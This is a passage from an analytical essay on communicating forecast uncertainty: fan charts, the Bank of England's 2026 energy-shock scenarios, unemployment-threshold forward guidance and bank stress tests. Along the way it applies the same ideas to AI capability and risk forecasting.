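Some arithmetic supports him. If a bank's bands were 40% too wide, as Wallis estimated, a researcher would need about 30 independent outcomes to have a four-in-five chance of detecting this with a standard test. She would need about 150 to detect that inflation exceeds the mode 60% of the time, as in the skewed example, when the bank assumes 50%. Year-ahead forecasts supply roughly one independent outcome a year, and the MPC could change the skew every quarter, so nobody could have learned in a working lifetime whether its judgments about skew were any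 good.

The judgments can still have value. The MPC may have been right in 2022 that inflation was more likely to exceed its forecast than to fall short, and policymakers who hold such a view should state it. But a sentence naming the risk and its rough probability lets readers examine the reasoning, which a lopsided band hides. The best compromise is probably a symmetric chart with its width taken from past errors, next to a written account of the main risks. The European Central Bank's charts are already symmetric and use past errors. In *Scenario Analysis as a Tool for Communicating Risks in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Millard (2026) likewise recommends scenarios for specific risks and fan charts for general uncertainty.

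### How AI assessments show uncertainty

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes most risks in words. For AI progress up to 2030, it discusses several paths, from a slowdown to a sharp acceleration, without choosing one. This avoids centring a band on an unlikely middle outcome. But nobody can later test the calibration of these paths unless someone assigns them probabilities.

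Charts of capability trends often quantify uncertainty in the measurements rather than in the forecast. METR, for example, draws error bars around each AI system's time horizon to show how much the estimate might change with a different sample of tasks or attempts. These error bars do not measure uncertainty about whether the trend will continue. A reader who sees a straight line through the measured points may trust its extension more than the evidence justifies.

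Forecasters could make a rough fan chart for benchmark scores by the Bank's original method. Respondents to AI Digest's survey about the end of 2025 forecast four benchmarks with percentage scores. The outcomes differed from their median forecasts by −7, 1, 13 and 20 points. The typical error, as a root mean square, was about 12 points, so a 90% band would extend about 20 points on either side of a forecast made a year ahead, or from 40% to 80% for a forecast of 60%. Four errors from a single year are very little evidence, and one fast-improving system could cause several large misses at once. Still, the band would have a stated basis, and forecasters could recalculate it each year. They would also have good reason to skew the band near the top of the scale, since no score can exceed 100%.

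Risk models can produce full distributions, but readers may misunderstand what varies. The range from Murray and colleagues' simulation, even after allowing for correlated errors, covers only average annual harm, and harm in any one year can differ a lot from the average. In the earlier example with AI help, 20 attempts a year, each with a 6% chance of causing a $50 million loss, gave expected annual harm of $60 million. Even if those figures were exactly right and the attempts were independent, there would be a 29% chance of no loss in a given year and about one chance in nine of losing $150 million or more. An insurer or a regulator planning for a bad year also needs the distribution of harm in a single year.

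### When readers take disagreement for probability

Many AI surveys publish the spread of experts' answers, which is easy to mistake for a range of likely outcomes. McMahon and colleagues' first experiment used dot plots that showed only how far nine forecasters disagreed. Readers couldn't work out from the dots how likely inflation was to fall in a given range, but more than three-quarters of participants from the public gave a probability anyway. Many also took the dots as a sign of low uncertainty, and some expert participants made the same mistake.

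Forecasters can agree closely about something that all of them find very uncertain. Suppose their best guesses for the year in which AI reaches some capability have a standard deviation of one year, and each forecaster's own uncertainty has a standard deviation of three. Combining their probability distributions with equal weights gives a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2 years. A chart of the best guesses shows only the one year of disagreement, which is a third of the uncertainty each forecaster has about the date. If they all rely on the same evidence, even 3.2 years may be too narrow.

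For a catastrophe that either happens or does not, a range of probability estimates cannot be read like a fan chart. Half of the estimates in Parry and colleagues' epidemic survey fell within a 200-fold range, but this does not mean the true risk has a 50% chance of lying in that range. A single event cannot test the range either, because the outcome cannot fall inside or outside it, as inflation can with a fan chart. Someone who had to act on two equally credible estimates of 0.1% and 1% would use their average, 0.55%, and treat the gap as a reason to look for better evidence.

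Researchers made a similar mistake in the first LEAP report with the question about "rapid" progress. LEAP already collects percentiles from each panellist for many questions, so its researchers can plot each person's range next to the spread of medians. For yes-or-no questions, they can publish the average probability and label the spread as disagreement between forecasters.

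## Scenario analysis with and without a central forecast

A fan chart shows how far inflation may end up from the central forecast, but not why. To build a scenario, forecasters change an assumption, such as the price of oil or how much households save, and work out what would follow. Bernanke wanted scenarios to partly replace the fan chart, and the Bank of England now publishes them regularly. In April 2026 it published three scenarios and no central forecast. Economists have argued since about whether scenarios can stand alone, as most AI scenarios already do.

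### What a scenario is for

A committee can use scenarios to compare policies. In February 2026 the Bank of England presented scenarios alongside its central projection so that the Monetary Policy Committee could consider how well different interest rates would perform in each one. A policy that works only if the central forecast comes true is less attractive than one that does tolerably well in every case.

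Scenarios can also be used to estimate the damage a risk would do. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) uses a hypothetical severe shock to private markets and the credit markets connected to them. The Bank stresses that this is not a forecast and keeps it separate from the MPC's scenarios. As with a bank stress test, the exercise doesn't require anyone to think the shock is likely.

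Finally, a scenario can test an assumption. *What if things are different* (Lombardelli, 2025) presents scenarios as a way to consider how the economy may differ from a baseline. To learn how much one assumption matters, staff have to change it and keep the others fixed.

Whether a scenario needs a baseline or a probability depends on its purpose. Measuring damage does not require a probability, but comparing policies usually does, because a policy that helps only in an unlikely case may not be worth adopting. Testing an assumption requires a baseline.

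### Three scenarios and no forecast

By April 2026, war in the Middle East had pushed oil from $64 a barrel to about $100. In February the Bank of England had expected inflation to fall to around 2% in the spring, but in March it was 3.3%. The Bank responded by publishing Scenarios A, B and C, and did not call any of them central. According to Taylor, the only other time in recent memory that the Bank had left out a central forecast was May 2020, when it published a single "illustrative scenario" for the pandemic.

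| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price, peak and end ($ a barrel) | 108, 72 | 108, 81 | 130, 92 |
| Gas price, peak and end (pence a therm) | 114, about 60 | 114, 86 | 211, 104 |
| Second-round effects | None | Modest | Strong and persistent |
| Household spending | Falls more than usual | Usual response | Usual response |
| Peak inflation | 3.6% | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Inflation in mid-2027 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 5.6% |
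| Inflation in mid-2028 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Inflation in mid-2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

In Scenario A, energy prices follow the futures markets. In Scenario B, they do so for six months, then follow the average of the futures price and a constant price. In Scenario C, energy prices rise to a level that options traders considered unlikely. The Bank did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. Each MPC member explained in the minutes how they were taking them into account.

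All three scenarios use the market path for interest rates, which peaks at 4.2% in 2027. In Scenario C that path leaves inflation above target throughout, so staff also calculated a path that is optimal in their model, with Bank Rate at about 5.25% by early 2027. This higher path brings inflation down sooner but raises the risk of a recession. Calculations like this assume that policymakers know which scenario they are in. In April they did not know this, and voted 8–1 to keep Bank Rate at 3.75%.

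The scenario letters made it easier for members to explain what they would do. In May, as investingLive (2026) reported, Swati Dhingra thought interest rates were already high enough that they would not need to rise if Scenario B came about. Sarah Breeden said the MPC would have to move quickly, and possibly forcefully, if the conflict dragged on and second-round effects became pronounced. The public would have learned much less about either member's plans from a single central forecast.

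### Taylor's grid

Energy prices and second-round effects can each be low, medium or high, which gives nine combinations. Taylor arranged them in a grid.

| | No second-round effects | Usual judgement | Stronger effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy prices follow futures | A | T | |
| Energy prices stay high for longer | | B | M |
| Energy prices rise sharply | | | C |

The published scenarios lie on the diagonal, so each step from A to B to C changes both factors. Scenario T, for "traditional", is what the Bank would normally have published as its central forecast, and its inflation path runs between those of A and B. Scenario M comes from another MPC member, Megan Greene, and combines B's energy prices with wage and price behaviour like that in C. Taylor also plotted the four remaining combinations, unnamed.

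The Bank's figures show how hard it is to separate the two factors when both change at once. In mid-2027, inflation is 2.4 percentage points higher in Scenario C than in B. Motor fuel and household energy bills directly account for 1.2 points, and the other 1.2 come from a mix of more expensive imports, firms' energy costs and second-round effects. By mid-2028 the direct effect has reversed and narrows the gap by 0.4 points, but inflation is still 0.9 points higher in C. The Bank did chart the contribution of second-round effects in B and C, but those in C were a response to a much larger energy shock. Unlike that chart, Scenario M can show what equally stubborn wage and price behaviour would do after a smaller shock.

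Scenario A also changed a third assumption by having households cut their spending more than usual. Readers could not tell from the published paths whether low inflation in the scenario came from cheap energy or from cautious households.

The diagonal is still a reasonable choice. The MPC judged that a larger and longer energy shock makes second-round effects more likely, in which case the off-diagonal corners of the grid are improbable. Taylor himself allows that the diagonal may be unavoidable. He also observed that, in the full grid, the inflation paths for a given path of energy prices barely differ over the first year and separate only in the second and third. The MPC could therefore be in Scenario M for a year while the inflation figures looked like Scenario B.

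### The central forecast returns

In July the Bank of England restored the central projection, alongside a "milder" and an "adverse" scenario. Inflation peaked at 3.2% in the central projection, 3.0% in the milder scenario and 4.5% in the adverse one. According to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary and Minutes July 2026* (2026), most members thought the range of likely energy prices had probably narrowed since April. The Bank said outcomes as bad as Scenario C were still possible but less likely.

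The central projection was out of date when the report came out. It used market prices from the three weeks to 20 July, which put oil at $76 for the third quarter. By publication, Brent crude was above $90, according to a Rabobank analysis in FXStreet's *Oil* (2026).

Energy prices kept rising. In November the Bank of England published a new central projection in which inflation reached about 5% in mid-2027, higher than the peak in July's adverse scenario. Gas futures had risen by about 65% since July, slightly more than the 60% rise in the adverse scenario. Oil for near-term delivery had risen by almost 40%, compared with an average of 30% in the scenario. But second-round effects were weaker in the November projection. They added a little over half a percentage point to inflation, on average, in the second half of the forecast, whereas in the adverse scenario they had peaked at a little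 over one point.

November's central projection therefore combined July's adverse energy prices with a milder response from wages and prices. None of July's three paths covered that combination, because they too paired higher energy prices with a stronger response. A reader who saw energy prices reach the adverse path and relied on that scenario would have expected too much wage growth.

Adverse scenarios should sometimes come true, so these events do not show that the MPC misjudged the risks in July. No one can show that it judged them well either, because the Bank said only that strong inflationary pressure was more likely than weak. If it had given the adverse energy path a one-in-ten or a one-in-three chance, outsiders could have started recording how often such paths occur.

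The November report has two scenarios alongside the central projection. The "weaker demand" scenario uses the same energy prices as the central projection, so it differs only in domestic spending, wages and prices. In the "adverse inflation" scenario, energy prices are higher and second-round effects are stronger.

| Inflation in November's projections | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
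| Weaker demand | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Central projection | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Adverse inflation | 5.5% | 3.0% | 2.2% |

These paths are further apart than July's, which partly answers an earlier complaint. In January, Robinson's *BOE Needs More Varied Scenarios* reported that Charles Bean, a former deputy governor, and Michael McMahon wanted scenarios that differed materially from one another, including one with a recession. The two scenarios in the November 2025 report had implied interest rates very close to those in the central projection, so the MPC had little to choose between.

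In July and November the Bank also kept a fan chart around the central projection, but it now expressed its view of the balance of risks through the scenarios and the text instead of the chart's skew.

### Whether the Bank's oil figures agree

Readers can check a scenario against events only if its assumptions come true, so they have to rely on its internal logic. Traders Union's *Bank of England oil shock forecasts face credibility questions*, which summarises a Financial Times article, reports a possible flaw in the logic of the Bank's April 2026 scenarios. In August 2025 the Bank published two sets of estimates of how oil prices affect growth and inflation, one from its main structural model and one from a statistical method. The newspaper applied these estimates to the energy prices in the scenarios. It got higher inflation than the Bank had published for Scenario B and much lower output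 for Scenarios B and C. One set of estimates implied a moderate recession by mid-2027.

The Bank's tables support the April half of this comparison. Growth in the year to mid-2027 is 0.8% in Scenario B and 0.5% in Scenario C, although oil peaks $22 higher in C and gas peaks at nearly twice the price. Output in C is only about 0.3% further below the economy's capacity than in B. In both the July and November reports, a path with oil about 30% higher and gas 50% to 60% higher also lowers growth a year ahead by only 0.2 percentage points.

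The August half of the comparison relies on the newspaper's calculation, and Traders Union gives reasons to be careful with it. The August estimates were three to four times larger than those of other major central banks and implied more inflation than financial markets expected. The effect of an oil shock also depends on interest rates, which follow the same market path in all the April scenarios.

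If the calculation is right, the Bank's estimates changed a great deal between the two reports, but the April ones look more believable. The stronger complaint is that the April report neither mentioned the earlier estimates nor explained the difference. A forecaster who changes an important relationship should publish the old scenario with the new estimate, so that readers can see how much of the change came from the news and how much from the model.

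### The dispute over leaving the forecast out

A central forecast can suggest that a committee knows more than it does. The newsletter Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch records that in March 2026 Per Jansson of Sweden's Riksbank said he found it difficult to identify a clear main scenario. In the same month, the European Central Bank dropped its fan charts, saying past errors were no longer a reliable guide, and published three alternative scenarios. Scenarios also let members who disagree support the same document, since a committee split over how long a war will last can still agree on what each length would do to inflation.

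Moore's *BOE Central Scenario Should Stress Uncertainty* reports that Huw Pill, the Bank of England's chief economist, thought the lack of a central case made it harder for the MPC to reach a collective view. McMahon told Moore that the public finds scenarios slightly harder to understand than a fan chart, and that he would usually want a central case with some uncertainty around it. He also saw a drawback in removing the forecast and later restoring it, because its return might suggest that the Bank had become more certain.

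Taylor goes further and argues that scenarios always depend on a central forecast, even if none is published. To build a scenario, staff have to decide what to change, by how much and from what starting point, so any error in the starting point carries over into every scenario. The Bank's work in April supports his argument. It published a six-month inflation projection that fitted both Scenarios A and B, and staff were later able to work out Scenario T. The Bank could therefore have produced a central forecast but chose not to publish one.

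Readers may also supply a forecast of their own. Taylor cites a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former MPC member, that people shown an odd number of scenarios tend to take the middle one as central. In TMGM's *BoE*, an analyst at the bank DBS does this with Scenario B, calling the case with oil at $108 and manageable second-round effects the "baseline". *Bank of England sounds warning of interest rate hikes ahead* (Kelso, 2026) instead opened with the extreme scenario, with inflation of 6.2% and interest rates of 5.25%, and only then explained that these figures were not a forecast. Two examples cannot show how most people read the report, but they do show that when the Bank withholds a central forecast, others choose the headline.

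Omitting the central forecast was defensible for one round, in the first weeks of a war. If the Bank omitted it regularly, outsiders would lose the one path they can later compare with what happened, and it would be harder to tell whether the Bank's forecasting had improved.

### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

A committee needs at least a rough idea of how likely its scenarios are. Suppose, for example, that it can hold interest rates or raise them, and that it measures the harm from inflation and lost output on a single scale.

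| Harm | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold rates | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Raise rates | 4 | 3 | 5 |

If Scenario C has a 5% chance and the other two are equally likely, the average harm is 2.0 from holding and 3.6 from raising, so the committee should hold. If all three scenarios are equally likely, the average harm is 5 from holding and 4 from raising, so it should raise. Raising becomes the better choice when the probability of C passes 22%.

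The committee could avoid probabilities by choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case harm. It would then raise rates, because the worst-case harm is 5 if it raises and 12 if it holds. But if staff had left out Scenario C, the committee would hold under the same rule. Whoever chooses the scenarios therefore has great power over the decision. Pill compared the two approaches in a March 2026 speech, which the Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch summarises. He showed that a small change in beliefs can cause a large jump in the preferred policy, and argued that policymakers should therefore look at scenarios that differ in kind.

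Bank staff have since worked out weights for the April scenarios. In *Making scenarios add up*, Brignone, Goel and colleagues (2026) turned each scenario into a distribution of possible inflation rates around its path. They then found the mixture of the three that best matched a reference distribution, taken from a survey of firms' inflation expectations for the year ahead. The best mixture put nearly two-thirds of the weight on Scenario B, one-third on C and almost none on A.

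One-third is a surprisingly large weight for Scenario C, whose energy prices Taylor places at about the 95th percentile of what options markets implied. But Taylor's figure refers only to energy prices, while the weight covers the whole spread of outcomes around the scenario, including many milder ones. The weight also reflects the beliefs of firms, which may expect high inflation for reasons unrelated to oil. The weight on A may be near zero simply because B covers similar outcomes, since their paths are just 0.3 percentage points apart in mid-2027.

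The weights also depend on what the scenarios are compared with. When Brignone and colleagues compared the best interest rates for each scenario, according to the staff's model, with those implied by options markets, Scenario C's weight rose to two-fifths. McMahon told Moore that the exercise was a useful cross-check, but that the surveyed firms did not have the Bank's three scenarios in mind when they answered.

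The method is better at showing whether a set of scenarios leaves something out. By Brignone and colleagues' measure, the mixture of all three scenarios covered 99% of the risks in the firms' distribution, compared with 87% to 89% without Scenario C. According to the Bank of England's *The inaugural Macro Modelling for Monetary Policy Forum*, the economist Domenico Giannone showed that a similar test before 2008 would have pointed to the value of a more extreme downside case than the ones Federal Reserve staff were using. However, the test can only find risks that appear in the reference distribution, and a reference built from calm years may leave out the same disasters as the scenarios.

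Taylor would like the Bank to give the public some guidance on probabilities. Probabilities of outcomes, such as a 25% chance that inflation exceeds 4% in mid-2027, would be the easiest to check because the inflation rate is published. Nobody can say whether Scenario C as a whole happened, because no real economy will follow its oil price, wage growth and spending exactly.

### Telling which scenario is under way

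An outcome can mislead forecasters if it matches a scenario but has a different cause. In December 2024 the Riksbank published a scenario in which American tariffs raised Swedish import prices. Inflation then rose much as it did in the scenario, but the cause was a temporary jump in food prices, as Anna Seim, a deputy governor, explained in a speech that the Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch describes. Higher interest rates were appropriate in the tariff scenario but not in response to the jump in food prices. Forecasters therefore have to monitor the steps that lead to an outcome as well as the outcome itself. In July the Bank of England set out a framework for monitoring second-round effects for this purpose, and warned that learning how strong they were would take time.

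Taylor recommends the European Central Bank's practice of keeping a library of scenarios under continuous review, so that policymakers can use one when a risk grows and staff do not have to design it in a hurry. The Riksbank has published alternative scenarios since 2007. In the BIS survey of 25 central banks, the share using scenarios to communicate uncertainty rose from about 15% in 2006 to 45% in 2025, according to the Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch. More central banks now include an interest rate path in each scenario, so the public can see how policy would respond.

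### Scenarios for AI

Most institutional AI scenarios look more like the Bank's April report than its July one. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has described four paths for AI up to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It treats all four as plausible and uses none as the baseline. Having four paths means readers have no middle one to settle on, though "progress continues" still sounds like a baseline. The OECD advises governments but cannot commit them to a response.

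The paths in the International AI Safety Report 2026 also have no baseline or probabilities, but the report suggests what could cause them. For example, a shortage of data or energy could cause a slowdown, and AI that speeds up AI research could cause an acceleration. Readers can watch for these causes, but the report doesn't specify what measurement would show that one of the paths had begun.

Governments have mainly used AI scenarios to test policies. In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science wrote five for the year 2030, including one in which AI disappoints and another in which very capable systems leave society in a precarious position. It gave them no probabilities, and they differ in several ways at once, including how capable AI is, who controls it and how widely people use it. An official can check whether a policy would work in each scenario, but if it fails in one, it is hard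 to tell which difference was responsible, as with the Bank's diagonal.

Central banks have done little AI scenario analysis. In 2025, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas charted four scenarios for American living standards: a continuation of the past trend, a modest boost from AI, an explosive rise, and human extinction. They saw little evidence for putting much weight on either extreme. The exercise had a clear baseline and a rough verbal probability, but no indicators or policy response.

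The Bank of England has treated AI as a risk outside its scenarios. In July it listed AI among the influences on inflation that the scenarios did not explore, although demand for chips was already raising import prices. In November the Bank reported that firms expect AI to raise their productivity growth by about 0.9 percentage points a year over the next three years. If all of that extra growth came on top of the Bank's assumed trend of 1%, output per worker after three years would be about 2.7% higher than the trend implies. The Bank estimates the economy's spare capacity in late 2026 at about 1%, so an AI scenario could change its view of interest rates substantially. The Bank already has a baseline to compare such a scenario with and policy rules to work out a response.

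AI risk assessors could also use the grid. In the earlier example, AI-assisted attacks had an expected harm of $60 million a year. Suppose that faster AI progress doubles the chance of success and better defences halve it.

| Expected annual harm | Defences improve | Defences stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress continues | $30 million | $60 million |
| AI progress accelerates | $60 million | $120 million |

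The full grid shows that defences matter as much as AI progress in this example. A report that published only the best and worst cases would show a fourfold difference, which readers might attribute entirely to AI progress.

Indicators are easier to find for capability than for harm. On METR's stricter measure, for example, task length would grow from 3.1 hours in May 2026 to about 10 hours a year later if it doubled every seven months, and to about 25 hours if it doubled every four. Assessors could publish both figures in advance and say what they would do if the result was closer to the higher one, such as testing again sooner than planned. Losses from cyberattacks are a less reliable indicator, for the reason the Riksbank discovered. Losses might rise as expected in a scenario, but because criminal groups had recruited more people, and restricting access to an AI system would then do little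 to reduce them.

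## Numerical triggers in monetary policy and bank stress tests

An institution that watches an indicator can also announce what it will do when the indicator reaches a set level. Central banks did this with unemployment a few years after the 2008 crisis. Bank supervisors similarly require a bank to have enough capital to survive a hypothetical recession. Several of these commitments went wrong, for different reasons that need different remedies.

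### Two unemployment thresholds

By 2012 the Federal Reserve had cut its interest rate almost to zero. It could still lower long-term borrowing costs by persuading investors that the rate would stay there, a practice called forward guidance. The Los Angeles Times' *Fed to tie interest rate to job gains* recounts that the Fed at first named a date, which it moved to late 2014 and then to mid-2015. But investors could not tell from a date how the Fed would change its plan if the economy changed.

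In December the Federal Reserve (2012) switched to a threshold. It expected to keep its rate near zero at least as long as unemployment, then 7.7%, stayed above 6.5%. This applied only while the committee projected inflation of no more than 2.5% one to two years ahead and longer-term inflation expectations stayed stable. The committee also said it would consider other information, such as additional labor market measures.

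The MPC followed in August 2013, when British unemployment was 7.8%. According to the Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013), it intended to keep Bank Rate at 0.5% at least until unemployment fell to 7%. Any of three "knockouts" would cancel the guidance:

- the MPC thought inflation more likely than not to be 2.5% or higher in 18 to 24 months;
- medium-term inflation expectations drifted away from the target;
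- the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that low rates threatened financial stability in a way that regulators could not contain.

| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment threshold | 6.5% | 7% |
| Expected to be reached | During 2015 | Even chance by the third quarter of 2016 |
| Reached | April 2014 | Three months to February 2014 |
| First rate rise | December 2015 | November 2017 |

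Both central banks expected unemployment to take a long time to fall to their thresholds. In the projections that the Federal Reserve (2012) published with its statement, most policymakers put unemployment between 6.8% and 7.3% at the end of 2014 and between 6.0% and 6.6% at the end of 2015. A straight line between the midpoints of these ranges reaches 6.5% around August 2015, about 16 months after unemployment actually did.

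The British forecast missed by more. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report August 2013* (2013) estimated that unemployment was as likely to reach 7% before the third quarter of 2016 as after it. City A.M.'s *Bank of England plays down faster fall in unemployment says Capital Economics* reported that the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee later put the chance of reaching the threshold in the last quarter of 2014 at two in five. Unemployment was already 6.9% in the three months to February 2014.

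### Why unemployment fell so fast

The Bank expected output per worker to recover along with demand, which would let firms produce more without hiring many people. Productivity barely improved, and firms hired instead. With about 30 million people in work, a 1.5 percentage point shortfall in productivity growth means roughly 450,000 extra jobs a year for the same growth in output. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014) reported that employment had risen by almost half a million since the previous August.

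Mark Carney, then the Bank's governor, had described the threshold as "robust" to uncertainty about productivity. He reasoned that if productivity grew quickly, unemployment would fall slowly and interest rates would stay low for longer. If productivity was weak, unemployment would fall quickly and the MPC would reconsider rates sooner. This reasoning was sound as long as falling unemployment meant the economy was running out of spare capacity.

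By February 2014 the MPC no longer thought unemployment was a good enough measure of spare capacity. Inflation had dropped to 2% sooner than expected, and many people wanted to work longer hours. Staff had also lowered their estimate of the unemployment rate that the economy could sustain in the medium term, from about 6.5% to between 6% and 6.5%. The MPC put spare capacity at 1% to 1.5% of output, and unemployment accounted for only half of it.

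The American threshold had a similar weakness, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2014) reported that unemployment fell from 6.7% in March to 6.3% in April, below the threshold. In the same survey, the number of people in work fell slightly and the labour force shrank by 806,000. If the share of adults in the labour force had stayed at its March level, unemployment would have risen to 6.8%.

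One month's survey is noisy, and a separate survey of employers showed strong hiring in April. But the pattern also holds over the previous year, when unemployment fell from 7.5% to 6.3%. If the share of adults in the labour force had not changed, unemployment would have fallen only to 7.1%. Some of those who left had retired for good, so 7.1% overstates the remaining slack, but 6.3% probably understates it.

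Sampling error matters too when a commitment depends on a single figure. The margin of error on the British unemployment rate was about 0.3 percentage points either way, so a reading of 6.9%, taken on its own, leaves roughly a one-in-four chance that the true rate was still above 7%.

### Thresholds that readers took for triggers

Both central banks said that crossing the threshold would lead them to reconsider interest rates, without committing them to a rise. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2012) record that a few policymakers feared people would treat the number as a trigger anyway. The fear was reasonable, since the Bank of England's *Minutes November 2013* (2013) report that most economists in a Reuters survey expected the first British rise within two quarters of unemployment reaching 7%. The rise came more than three and a half years after unemployment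 reached that level, and after the MPC had cut rates again in 2016.

As unemployment approached the thresholds, both committees replaced them with qualitative guidance. In December 2013 the Federal Reserve added that rates would probably stay near zero "well past the time" that unemployment fell below 6.5%. In March 2014 it dropped the number and said it would assess a wide range of information on jobs, inflation and financial markets (Federal Reserve, 2014). Narayana Kocherlakota voted against the change, arguing that the new wording weakened the commitment to bring inflation back up to 2%. The MPC said in its new guidance that it would aim to use up spare capacity over two to three years, and that rates would rise only gradually, to a level well below their pre-crisis average of 5%.

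Janet Yellen, who chaired the Federal Reserve by then, defended the threshold in its *Transcript of Chair Yellen’s Press Conference* (2014). She explained that while unemployment was above 6.5%, the committee knew it was far from full employment, so a simple rule was safe. She said the committee needed more indicators as it got closer to that goal, and that it had never considered unemployment a "sufficient statistic" for the labour market.

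This is a fair defence of a limited promise, since neither central bank raised rates before its threshold was reached. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report May 2014* (2014) also noted little market reaction when the new guidance replaced the old. But the thresholds barely helped investors predict what would happen afterwards.

The Federal Reserve forecast its own decision better than it forecast unemployment. In December 2012, 13 of 19 policymakers expected the first rate rise to be appropriate in 2015, and the Federal Reserve (2015) announced it in December of that year. Unemployment had fallen faster than they expected, which was a reason to raise rates earlier, but inflation had been lower, which was a reason to raise them later. A binding trigger at 6.5% unemployment would have forced a rise about 20 months before the committee thought one was right.

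The British inflation knockout had a flaw that never mattered in practice. The MPC based it on its own inflation forecast, which depended on its estimate of spare capacity. If the MPC had overestimated spare capacity, it would have kept rates low for too long and also forecast too little inflation, so the knockout would have failed when it was most needed. The Bank recognised this and added the knockout on inflation expectations, which it judged from markets and outside surveys.

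### Australia and the year 2024

The Reserve Bank of Australia also made its promise depend on the economy. In March 2020 it said it would not raise its interest rate, the cash rate, until it was making progress towards full employment and was confident that inflation would stay within its target of 2% to 3%. In November it tightened the condition by requiring actual inflation to be within the target, and added that it did not expect to raise the rate for at least three years. From February 2021 it said it did not expect the economy to meet the conditions "until 2024 at the earliest", but it raised the rate in May 2022.

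The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* describes how the Bank arrived at the 2024 date. The Bank used its central forecast to work out when the economy would meet its conditions for raising rates. The date was therefore a conditional forecast, and its accuracy depended on the underlying forecast for inflation and wages.

Philip Lowe, the governor, said that a rate rise depended on "the data, not the date". But he repeated that the central scenario was 2024, according to ABC News' *Reserve Bank holds interest rates at record low, sticks to 2024 forecast*. Journalists and investors focused on the year, which was easier to remember than the conditions. The review accepts that the bank should have stressed those conditions more.

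A second policy made the date hard to change. By 2021, the Reserve Bank had promised to hold the yield on a government bond maturing in April 2024 at 0.1%. Investors would accept such a low return only if they expected the cash rate to stay about as low until then. If the bank had brought its date forward, investors would have sold the bond, and the bank would have had to buy large amounts of it or abandon the 0.1% target.

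After unexpectedly high inflation figures, the yield rose above the target. On 2 November 2021, Lowe (2021) announced in *Today's Monetary Policy Decision* that the bank was giving up the target. Its central scenario was still consistent with no interest rate rise until 2024, though Lowe said an earlier one was possible. The Bank of Canada had more freedom. In October 2020 it expected to meet its own conditions in 2023, and six months later it moved the date to the second half of 2022.

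The review concludes that guidance should usually be qualitative and cover a short period, with conditions that refer to inflation and unemployment. The bank's emphasis on wages had led many commentators to think it had a wage target. The bank may still use stronger guidance when interest rates are near zero, after preparing for several scenarios. The review also suggests that the bank might have changed the date sooner if it had paid more attention to the risk of a stronger economy. The bank could also have published a probability that rates would rise before 2024, which would have made the date harder to mistake for a promise.

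### How a stress test produces a pass or a fail

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders and absorbs losses. Supervisors divide it by the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more, to get a capital ratio. In a stress test, they choose a severe scenario, use a model to estimate the losses it would cause, subtract those from the bank's capital and income, and compare the resulting ratio with a minimum.

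Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $8 billion of capital, and would earn $1.5 billion before losses during a scenario in which house prices fall by 20%. The loss model predicts losses of 1% of assets, plus 0.15 percentage points for every 1% fall in house prices, which comes to 4% of assets, or $4 billion. The bank ends with $5.5 billion of capital. Ignoring any change in its assets, its capital ratio is 5.5%, and it passes if the minimum is 5%.

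The test result depends as much on the supervisor's choices as on the bank's condition. The same bank would fail if the supervisor set the minimum at 6%, chose a harsher scenario, or used a loss model that responded more strongly to house prices.

| Capital ratio after the stress | Losses rise 0.15 points per 1% fall | Losses rise 0.25 points per 1% fall |
|---|---|---|
| House prices fall by 20% | 5.5% | 3.5% |
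| House prices fall by 30% | 4.0% | 1.0% |

Making the scenario harsher lowers the ratio by 1.5 points, and correcting the model lowers it by 2 points. Doing both lowers it by 4.5 points, because the corrected model's stronger response then applies to a larger fall in prices. A supervisor who gets both the scenario and the model slightly wrong can therefore pass a bank that is close to collapse.

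### The test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Both mistakes occurred in the American test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), used a stress test to decide how much capital they needed. The companies still met that requirement in mid-2008, but the government took control of them that September.

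Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, call OFHEO's stress test "a spectacular failure". They studied how it modelled 30-year fixed-rate mortgages and found that OFHEO never changed the model or its parameters while the rule was in force, and that the test's house-price scenario was not severe enough.

These problems appeared in the most ordinary kind of American mortgage, so the exotic loans of the housing boom cannot fully explain the failure. Data on missed payments also kept arriving while the test was in use, so OFHEO could have compared the model's predictions with actual defaults well before the crash.

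*Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2013), an earlier version of the study, describes the test as complex and fully disclosed, so secrecy was not the problem either. Publishing a model lets outsiders find its faults, but someone still has to look for them and have the authority to make changes. Publication can also do harm, because companies can see which loans require too little capital and buy more of them.

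### Dexia and the American test of 2009

In July 2011 the European Banking Authority published stress test results for 90 banks. To pass, a bank needed core capital of at least 5% of risk-weighted assets after a hypothetical two-year downturn. Eight banks fell short, by a total of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a French-Belgian lender, passed easily with 10.4%. In October the governments of Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to rescue it.

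The scenario was too mild in one important respect. It did not include a default by any European government, even though investors already doubted that Greece would repay its debts in full. But a harsher scenario might not have caught Dexia. The bank had financed long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, and it got into trouble when other institutions stopped lending to it. The test measured whether banks had enough capital to absorb losses, but did not directly test whether they could keep borrowing.

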